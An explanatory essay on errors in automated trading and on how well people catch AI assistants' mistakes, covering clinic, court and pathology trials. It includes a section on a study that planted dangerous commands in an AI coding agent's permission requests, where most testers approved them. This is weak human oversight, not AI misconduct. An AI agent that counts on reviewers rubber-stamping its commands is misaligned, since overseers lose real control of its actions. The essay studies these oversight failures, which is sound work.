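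Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, argue that it was a normal accident. US shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, where thousands of participants follow different strategies, so their interactions are complex. The venues are also tightly coupled, because programs monitor one another's orders and the fastest can react within millionths of a second.

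That afternoon, a mutual fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, that tracked the US stock market. Other programs detected the selling, predicted that prices would fall further and sold as well. Their sales pushed prices down, which set off more selling. The fall spread from futures to shares, and a few shares briefly traded for a penny.

Several safeguards then seem to have added to the fall. Trading firms usually get prices directly from each exchange and check them against a slower public feed that combines all the exchanges. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's data for the public feed fell behind by more than 20 seconds on average for several stocks, while its direct feed was only about 0.008 seconds late. The two sets of prices no longer matched, so many firms' programs stopped trading, as designed. This kept each firm from trading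 on data that might be wrong, but it removed potential buyers from the market while prices were falling. Some orders also moved from New York to Nasdaq, a rival exchange, and overwhelmed its systems.

Regulators said in their official report that these data checks did not play a dominant role in the crash, but later researchers, whom Min and Borch follow, thought the checks were a critical part of it. The regulators did confirm that the rapid price drops themselves led firms to reduce or halt their trading.

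Stop-loss orders can cause a similar problem. These are instructions to sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, to limit the owner's losses. Suppose three firms hold the same share, with stop-losses at $98, $96 and $94. If the price dips to $98, the first firm's sale might push it to $96. The second firm then sells and pushes it to $94, where the third sells too. Each instruction is sensible for the firm that gave it, but no firm can see the others' levels in advance.

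Prices recovered from the Flash Crash after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, paused trading for five seconds. The pause apparently helped to end the crash, although Min and Borch cite the crash in support of Perrow's claim that safeguards can make accidents worse. It probably helped because an exchange's pause stops buyers and sellers together, while a firm that pauses alone leaves the others with one fewer buyer. Earlier halts in New York did not help, perhaps because the same shares could still trade elsewhere.

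### A firm that switched itself off

Min and Borch studied whether the habits of high-reliability organizations could work in automated trading. Between 2017 and 2020, they and their colleagues did 189 interviews at 141 institutions, mostly at firms that specialize in trading by algorithm. They also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London company with about 50 staff. Since 2014, Tyler Capital had used a machine-learning system to devise all its trading strategies from data, while most firms still relied on rules that people wrote. Min and Borch interviewed 18 people there, some several times, visited three times and read 324 pages of internal documents.

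Tyler's trading server was next to the Chicago exchange's computers, and staff monitored it from London over two transatlantic cables. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut them both.

The server could still trade, but staff could no longer watch its orders closely. They received an automatic alert about the lost connection, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had already written. Staff switched to a manual monitoring tool from the exchange. It worked, but more slowly than the usual connection, and the head of trading decided it wasn't good enough. He used the kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders, and Tyler left the market. When the network came back about twelve hours later, staff checked the system and every order, kept a backup network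 running for another twelve hours, and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

Other firms routinely use their kill switches when they are losing too much money. Tyler used its switch before anything had gone wrong with the trading, because staff could not see well enough. Min and Borch match Tyler's response to the five habits of high-reliability organizations. For example, they count it as deference to expertise that the head of trading, not the machine-learning experts, led the response.

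In 2018, Tyler also hired a law firm to test it with an imaginary disaster and then a mock legal case. In the scenario, several failures led the trading system to build up huge positions and cause a market panic while the monitoring was defective. Staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The law firm called the protections "extremely strong", but Tyler tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

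This is good evidence that a trading firm can adopt these habits, but weaker evidence that they prevent losses. Tyler was unusually committed to them, and Min and Borch suggest it gave up its anonymity partly because it hoped to set a standard for the industry. The cables also broke before the researchers began their visits, so the researchers reconstructed the response from interviews and records, which they checked against each other.

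Even this well-prepared firm took almost 30 minutes to press the switch. For comparison, Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Min and Borch think staff would have reacted faster if the trading itself had gone wrong, but conclude that good habits probably need the support of automatic controls when machines act this quickly.

### When one firm's caution harms others

Withdrawing was prudent for Tyler, but if many firms withdraw at once, people who need to sell can't find buyers and prices fall further. Min and Borch therefore argue that high-reliability practices can, in some conditions, make the whole market less stable.

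Their evidence for this comes from the Flash Crash. They did not measure what Tyler's exit did to the market, and one medium-sized firm leaving on an ordinary day probably did very little. The danger depends on many firms with similar rules meeting the same trigger at once.

High-reliability researchers had largely overlooked this possibility because they studied what happens inside organizations. A sailor who aborts a landing on an aircraft carrier doesn't make other carriers less safe. In a market, however, each firm's actions affect the conditions in which the others operate.

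One possible remedy is to require some firms to keep trading. Exchanges give benefits to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell so that others can always trade. On the old New York trading floor, people in a similar role had to buy when prices fell, even at a loss. Min and Borch found weaker duties at modern exchanges. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excused them during extreme volatility.

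A stricter duty to keep trading would conflict with what Tyler did. A firm that can't monitor its own system might cause another failure like Knight Capital's if it has to keep trading. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance the two dangers, but they don't say how. A duty to keep trading when prices fall, with an exception for firms that can't control or monitor their own systems, would cover the cable incident. It would not settle whether firms should have kept trading during the Flash Crash, when they had good reasons to doubt their data.

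### Three people and one wrong belief

Banks often rely on people to check large payments. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money, including the full amount Revlon still owed.

A contractor's employee had entered the payment, a second employee of the contractor had checked it, and a Citibank manager had given final approval. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 trial court ruling explains how all three missed the mistake. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal, the sum borrowed, to an internal account by filling in three fields on the screen. The first employee filled in only the one labeled "principal", and the other two also believed that this was enough.

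The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. The warning would have looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

The three approvals of the Revlon payment gave little protection because the approvers shared the same wrong belief about the software. Suppose, hypothetically, that two reviewers each catch 70% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 9% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 30% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. The later checks in the San Francisco overdose also shared a source of error, which in that case was a wrong order.

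Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court ruled that they could keep the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, two years after the payment. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Jane Fraser, chief executive of Citibank's parent, Citigroup, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating.

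### An order with 711 warnings

By then, Citigroup had also made a costly mistake in a process with many automatic checks. On May 2, 2022, a trader in its London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, and created an order worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what happened at each check:

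| Check | What people saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the order screen | −58,000,000 | The trader thought it was right |
| Pop-up with 711 warnings | The first 18 lines | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it; fixed limits stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation | About $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Automatic checks in the trading system | Alerts and suspended orders | The system blocked $7 billion and later suspended $163 billion |
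| Desk covering for absent staff | 284 alerts about large orders | Nobody passed them on |
| Separate risk team | Eight alerts, after a filter removed the rest | The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order |

The first check failed because the price feed was down. The screen should have multiplied the number of units by the price of the index, but the software used −1 as the price, so the trader saw the number they had just typed with a minus sign. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader checked only this one.

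The pop-up was poorly designed. Traders could override the warnings without scrolling down to read them, and one important warning said only that the software could not find the order's total value. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of large UK financial firms, describes earlier problems. In 2020, Citigroup's own auditors found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate. Later that year, another trader clicked past a pop-up during a smaller incident and explained that it appeared frequently. Hospital doctors had similarly learned to dismiss drug alerts.

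Missing the error at the final confirmation is harder to excuse. The box showed a total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and hundreds of other lines did not surround it. But the trader had already seen the expected number once and may have treated the last box as a formality.

While the order was selling, the covering desk noticed that European markets were falling. Its staff phoned other desks and read the news to find out why, but didn't connect the fall with the alerts on their own system. The desk normally looked after outside clients' orders and had taken over the monitoring eight minutes before the trader sent the order.

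The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of the expected position. The trader canceled the order three minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million.

Automatic limits stopped or suspended about 94% of the original $444 billion, while the people monitoring orders stopped none of it. Spreading the sales over the rest of the day also helped, because it gave the trader time to notice the mistake. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling between the mistake and the market.

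Yet people had also made mistakes in setting those limits. Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total value of such an order since 2013, and the same cap in London would have blocked the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for over two years.

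The PRA describes an even clearer set-up error from 2021. Citigroup turned off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug turned off several other controls with it. A few months later, the system generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff did not, because the disabled control could no longer alert them.

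### Are the mistakes rarer but larger?

These cases suggest that automation in finance may have replaced many small mistakes with a few very large ones. They can't prove it, because they don't show how often mistakes happen. Regulators investigate orders that cause serious trouble and seldom write about the typing errors that a limit stops every day. Measuring the change would require counting mistakes and their costs per trade before and after automation, including the cheap mistakes that never reached a regulator.

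Min and Borch cite estimates that US markets have about fourteen small flash crashes every trading day. These estimates cover sudden price movements, not human mistakes, and without a similar count from the trading-floor era, we can't use them to judge whether automation made markets more or less stable.

Automation can reduce the number of mistakes while raising their average yearly cost. Suppose a firm's traders make 1,000 mistakes a year at $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Automation cuts these to 100, costing $1 million, but adds a one in twenty chance each year of losing $460 million. That risk adds an average of $23 million a year, bringing the total to $24 million. In most years the firm would have 90% fewer mistakes and much lower losses, so its managers would have good reason to think the automation had worked. But it would lower the average cost only if the large loss happened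 less than about once every 50 years.

The firm's losses also leave out what its mistakes cost others. In 37 of the stocks that Knight bought or sold by mistake, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. During Citigroup's 2022 order, a broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, although the regulators say only that the two coincided. Anyone who sold at the bottom lost money without making a mistake. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing such errors, which is a good argument for regulation.

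The pensions office could create similar problems for others. Suppose its agent stops all payments whenever the tax authority's records arrive late, so that nobody gets the wrong amount. That is cautious for one office. But if every benefits office in the country has the same rule, one late file could leave people without their pension, housing support and disability payments in the same week, even though each office's records would show no incorrect payments.

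## Do current AI assistants lower the total number of mistakes?

The finance cases lack a count of mistakes. Trials of AI assistants can provide one if they compare people doing the same kind of work with and without the assistant, and count every mistake in the finished work, whether a person or the assistant made it.

Easier measurements can be misleading. For example, a count of the mistakes an assistant prevented leaves out the ones it caused. Asking users doesn't help much either, because they tend to like their assistants even in trials where the number of mistakes hardly changed.

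### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officers' work. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes so far to the model. A green mark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means moderate concern, and the officer can choose whether to open it. A red alert pops up, and the officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

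*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given the assistant to about half of the officers. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the assistant. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

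After the first month, officers with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians also recorded the type of each error, and no type became more common, so there was no sign that mistakes had moved to another part of the visit.

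The software alone did not achieve this. During the first month the reductions were only 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance, and officers often left red alerts unresolved. Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. Pairs of physicians who read the same notes agreed only modestly about whether the notes contained an error. It is also not clear that patients benefited. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the assistant said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

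*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 paper by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial, which followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. Patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the result slightly favored the assistant but still wasn't statistically significant. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the assistant to one more.

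Experts who reviewed 2,000 of these visits did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when the officer had the assistant. Both results can be right, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician prescribes, and some errors do harm only years later. A few prevented errors may matter enormously. Michigan Public (2026), for example, reported that the tool led a clinician to find a child's heart defect. But such cases are too rare to show up reliably among 10,000 patients. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization would take more than 100,000 patients.

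### Fewer errors in the notes or in the care?

In both Nairobi studies, the physicians who counted errors read notes and never met the patients. A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that relying on notes alone can make an assistant look more useful than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

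These physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The share was less than one percentage point lower in the plans revised with the assistant, a difference that could easily be chance. By their count, health workers using the assistant forgot slightly fewer medicines and care instructions but ordered more unnecessary tests, which rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Academic doctors who only read the notes saw a much larger improvement than the physicians who had examined the patients. In a selected group of 59 patients, the academic doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The examining physicians saw an improvement of less than 4 points for the same patients, which was not statistically significant.

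One explanation is that notes contain only what the health worker asked about and wrote down. If the worker never asked about a symptom, it is missing from the notes that the model and later readers rely on, so a plan that fits the notes can still be wrong for the patient. That would mean the Nairobi figures overstate the improvement in care. But the academic doctors were also more highly trained, and they may have recognized benefits that the physicians at the clinics undervalued, since much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, which does most of its harm years later.

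Missing information can't be the whole problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had noted, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. Health workers followed about a third of all its suggestions and were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Yet in 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

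In Nairobi, by contrast, experts judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed only 20% of these alerts fully and 57% in part. Much of the possible benefit was lost because officers didn't act on good advice, while in Kano the advice itself was the weaker part.

### Reviewing debt cases in court

If a person sued by a debt collector doesn't respond, the court can give the collector a default judgment without a trial, but it must first check that the paperwork proves the debt. Staff attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases that the court had approved. It found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused the judgment.

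They then built an assistant that reads the case file and says whether it meets each of seven legal requirements, quoting the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, so errors fell by nearly half.

Unlike the court, though, the students often rejected valid paperwork when they worked without help. When they decided that a file failed the requirement about the date of the last payment, for example, they were right only 41% of the time, compared with 57% with the assistant. Preventing false alarms like these accounts for much of the overall gain. The court rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection.

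The court most needs help finding defects, but the evidence that the assistant provides it is weaker. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 cases in which the collector had asked for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. For the most serious defects, students with the assistant caught 9 of 11 and those without it caught 8. The students had ten minutes per case, so the assistant might help hurried staff more, or hurried staff might check its answers less carefully. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should help settle this.

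### The formula applied to lung slides

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report every number needed to work out where the remaining errors came from. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from images of lung tissue, once with an AI model's prediction in view and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of them started with the AI and half without it. This gave 5,264 pairs of diagnoses.

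Accuracy rose from 83.2% without the AI to 91.7% with it. The pathologists went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of the pairs and from right to wrong in 0.6%. The study's detailed counts supply each term of the formula for the remaining error rate:

| Term | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate, *h* | 883 of 5,264 | 16.8% |
| Assistant error rate, *a* | 120 of 5,264 | 2.3% |
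| Catch rate, *c* | 26 of 120 | 21.7% |
| False correction rate, *w* | 344 of 5,144 | 6.7% |
| Wrong predictions that got through, *a*(1 − *c*) | 94 of 5,264 | 1.8% |
| Right predictions but wrong diagnoses, (1 − *a*)*w* | 344 of 5,264 | 6.5% |
| Remaining error rate | 438 of 5,264 | 8.3% |

The assistant halved the error rate even though the pathologists caught only about a fifth of its mistakes. It made so few mistakes that the ones they missed added few errors. In nearly four fifths of the remaining errors, the assistant was right and the pathologist still gave a wrong diagnosis.

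"False correction" is a slightly misleading name for those 344 errors. In 324 of them, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the usual problem was keeping a mistaken view despite a correct prediction. In only 20 was the pathologist right without the AI but wrong when shown its correct prediction, and some of these may just reflect the normal variation in a person's judgment between two readings.

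If the pathologists had copied every prediction, they would have made 120 errors instead of 438. This isn't yet a good argument for removing them, because all eight worked at one hospital, and on a related task the model was clearly less accurate with slides from two other hospitals. If the pathologists' catch rate and false correction rate stayed the same, they would do worse with the AI than without it once it got more than about 14% of cases wrong. That is below their own error rate of 16.8%, so an assistant slightly better than the people using it could still make the results worse.

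The catch rate is also uncertain because the 120 wrong predictions came from just 15 cases, each seen by eight pathologists. Wrong predictions in another 15 cases might have been much easier or harder to catch.

The trial leaves several things unmeasured. The researchers prepared the slides and predictions, which left little room for set-up errors that a busy laboratory might make, such as running the wrong model on a slide. Each pathologist used the AI for only one round of cases, too short a time to show whether trust in it would grow and the catch rate would fall. The error rate also counts every mistake equally, although mistaking a malignant tumor for a benign one may be much worse than confusing two types of cancer.

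The median time per diagnosis fell from 95 seconds to 76, so a pathologist could read about 25% more cases in the same time. Even with those extra cases, the number of errors per day would fall by more than a third.

### When help adds work

Some health systems now offer primary care doctors AI drafts of replies to patients' written messages. Researchers at Dartmouth analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors from one rural health system. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026), drafts from several models were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask the question that mattered. In one case, a 32-year-old patient taking medicine for acid reflux wrote about persistent nausea. The draft suggested changing diet, while the doctor asked whether the patient might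 be pregnant.

This is good evidence that drafts can create extra work, but it doesn't show that they increase mistakes. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026), compares each draft with a clinician's reply, counting missing content as expected additions and content that doesn't match as expected deletions. A harmless extra sentence therefore counts as an expected deletion, although it isn't an error. The study had no group of doctors working without drafts, and it did not measure mistakes in the messages patients received.

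Other studies found no improvement or worse performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight, much as the lung pathologists did. It also describes a 2023 trial in which management consultants with AI worked about 25% faster on tasks the AI could do well. On a task just beyond the AI's abilities, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower among consultants who used it than among those who didn't. The job and the tool were the same in both cases, so a company that tested only the first kind of task would have expected a benefit everywhere.

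### Hundreds of experiments together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between 2020 and 2023. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

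*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes the analysis as finding that the losses came mostly from decisions, while people and AI together tended to do well at creating content. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open whether newer AI had solved the problem.

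The problem apparently persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the problem has grown.

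These averages don't count mistakes alone, because they cover speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, the pattern agrees with the lung trial, where the pathologists improved greatly but fell well short of the model. An organization can often make fewer mistakes than last year by adding an assistant, but to make the fewest possible it also has to test the assistant alone, which most of these experiments did not include.

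Much stronger models are also available now than those used in the Nairobi studies (GPT-4o) and the court study (GPT-4.1). Better models should make fewer errors, but they won't automatically make people more willing to accept correct advice. In the lung trial, a perfect model would have removed at most the 94 errors that began with a wrong prediction. If the pathologists' false correction rate had stayed the same, about 350 errors would have remained.

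### What separates gains from losses

The assistant's accuracy on the particular task seems to matter most. Pathologists gained a lot from the lung model, which was right in 97.7% of cases, compared with 83.2% for the pathologists alone. In Kano, where the model's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to hurt as to help, the health workers gained almost nothing. Across experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains where the AI was better than the people. Organizations need to test accuracy on their own cases, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that the same worker does.

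How quickly a person can check the output also matters. The court assistant quoted the sentence that stated the date of the last payment, so a student could verify the date in seconds instead of searching some 55 pages. The requirements that involved this kind of search had the largest time savings, at 30% to 34%. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the time saving was smaller and could have been chance. The assistant's answers averaged about 93% accuracy alone and the students' about 94% with its help, so this is one of the few cases where the combination may have done slightly better than either alone.

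A quotation can confirm what a file contains, but it is less useful for noticing what the file leaves out. For example, a doctor can quickly check that a drafted reply gives the right dose, but has to think through the patient's problem to notice that the reply should have asked about pregnancy. That thinking is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

It also makes a difference whether the assistant checks the person or the person checks the assistant. AI Consult lets the officer do the work first. Suppose that people get a share *h* of cases wrong, the assistant flags a share *s* of those errors, and people correct a share *f* of the ones it flags. False alarms also lead them to spoil a share *v* of their correct work. The remaining error rate is:

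*h*(1 − *sf*) + (1 − *h*)*v*

If a checking assistant flags nothing, the error rate stays at *h*, provided people work as carefully as before. With a drafting assistant, the rate can rise above *h*, because each of the assistant's errors stays in the work unless somebody catches it.

People might work less carefully if they expect the software to catch their slips, as participants apparently did in the prescribing experiment with software alerts. In Nairobi, officers instead seem to have learned from the alerts, at least over eleven weeks. Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the first entry in any section set off a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Among those who couldn't, it stayed between 45% and 50%.

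The Kano study shows that checking isn't always the better arrangement, since health workers there also wrote their plans before they saw any advice. Checking also saves little time. In the second Nairobi trial, the median visit took 11 minutes with or without the assistant.

Suppose clerks in the pensions office get 8% of letters wrong, a checking assistant flags 60% of those errors, and the clerks correct 80% of the ones it flags. If false alarms also lead them to spoil 0.5% of their correct letters, the remaining error rate is about 4.6%. That is slightly worse than the 3.95% in the first office, where a good assistant wrote the drafts and also saved time, but about half the 9.28% in the second office, where the drafting assistant was poor. An office that doesn't know whether its assistant is good or poor could start by having it check the clerks' letters and write drafts that nobody sends.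 Comparing those drafts with the final letters would let the office estimate the assistant's error rate before sending pensioners anything it drafted.

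## How often do reviewers catch an AI assistant's mistakes?

An office can estimate its assistant's error rate by comparing unsent drafts with the letters its clerks wrote themselves. How often clerks catch the assistant's mistakes is harder to measure, because a wrong draft that a clerk approved looks the same in the records as a correct one. Researchers therefore put known mistakes into an assistant's output, ask people to check it, and count how many they miss.

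### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Each doctor received 18 drafts, four of which contained an error. The doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four.

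Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed. At least 65% of the doctors missed the error in each draft, but no more than 45% sent that draft unedited, so at least 20% must have edited it without correcting the error. An office that treats every edited draft as a caught error will therefore overestimate how many errors its staff catch.

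The study had no group of doctors who answered the same messages without drafts. Some doctors might have missed the blood clot even without a draft, so the result measures how well doctors check drafts, not how many errors the drafts cause. Doctors at work can also ignore a poor draft and write a new reply, so they may do better than doctors who have to work through all 18. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts they were offered and needed to edit nearly all of those they used.

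Qazi and colleagues tested AI advice rather than AI drafts in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

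Doctors offered sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice that was faulty in some cases scored 73.3%. The second score understates the effect of the faulty advice because it includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the faulty cases. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

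These scores can't be turned into a catch rate, because a doctor could get the diagnosis wrong and still earn some of the marks for the case. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so we don't know whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone. It does show that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested warning signals.

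### Approving an agent's commands

People who supervised an agent had the lowest catch rate. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with the agent in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

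Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers who saw it early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Programmers may well do better in their own work, because the testers had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was moving most users away from manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But even if programmers at work rejected three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

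The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester met only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If testers who approved requests quickly were also more likely to reach 50 of them, part of the fall came from differences between testers rather than from how long they had been working.

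In real use, people approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which is more informative. They may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't mean they find more errors in plans, but it suggests that they don't approve everything the agent proposes.

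### Which errors people notice

Catch rates can differ greatly within a single task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had picked out the figures, but the researchers had written them. Each person checked ten figures. The results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

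People caught 82% of typing mistakes in the figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the figure was in the right place but broke a rule in the instructions. People also struggled to judge one correct figure, which only 21% accepted, because it depended on a distinction between two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. In the pensions office, a clerk can compare an amount with the file in seconds, but a clerk who doesn't understand the rule behind the amount may approve wrong letters and change correct ones.

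The experiment also tested whether effort discourages corrections. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, versus 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' other characteristics.

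The extra work lowered the catch rate but also reduced false corrections, and the results were no worse overall. That balance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. More than half of the figures in this experiment were wrong, so missed errors counted heavily. With an assistant that is usually right, the drop in false corrections could matter more, and the extra work might improve the results. But it would do more harm than good if the missed errors were much more serious than the false corrections it prevents.

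Participants who had expressed more negative views of AI a week earlier were more accurate. They rejected more correct figures than AI enthusiasts did, but they caught enough additional errors to make up for it.

Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had been to university. Participants looked briefly at a picture of an aircraft, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to identify the aircraft as friendly or hostile, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

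Cadets learn about AI at West Point, but they also differed from the public in other ways. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. After adjustment for practice scores, the two groups still differed in how often they followed bad advice. However, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

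Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI because, judging by the number of trials, the count appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

### When review works

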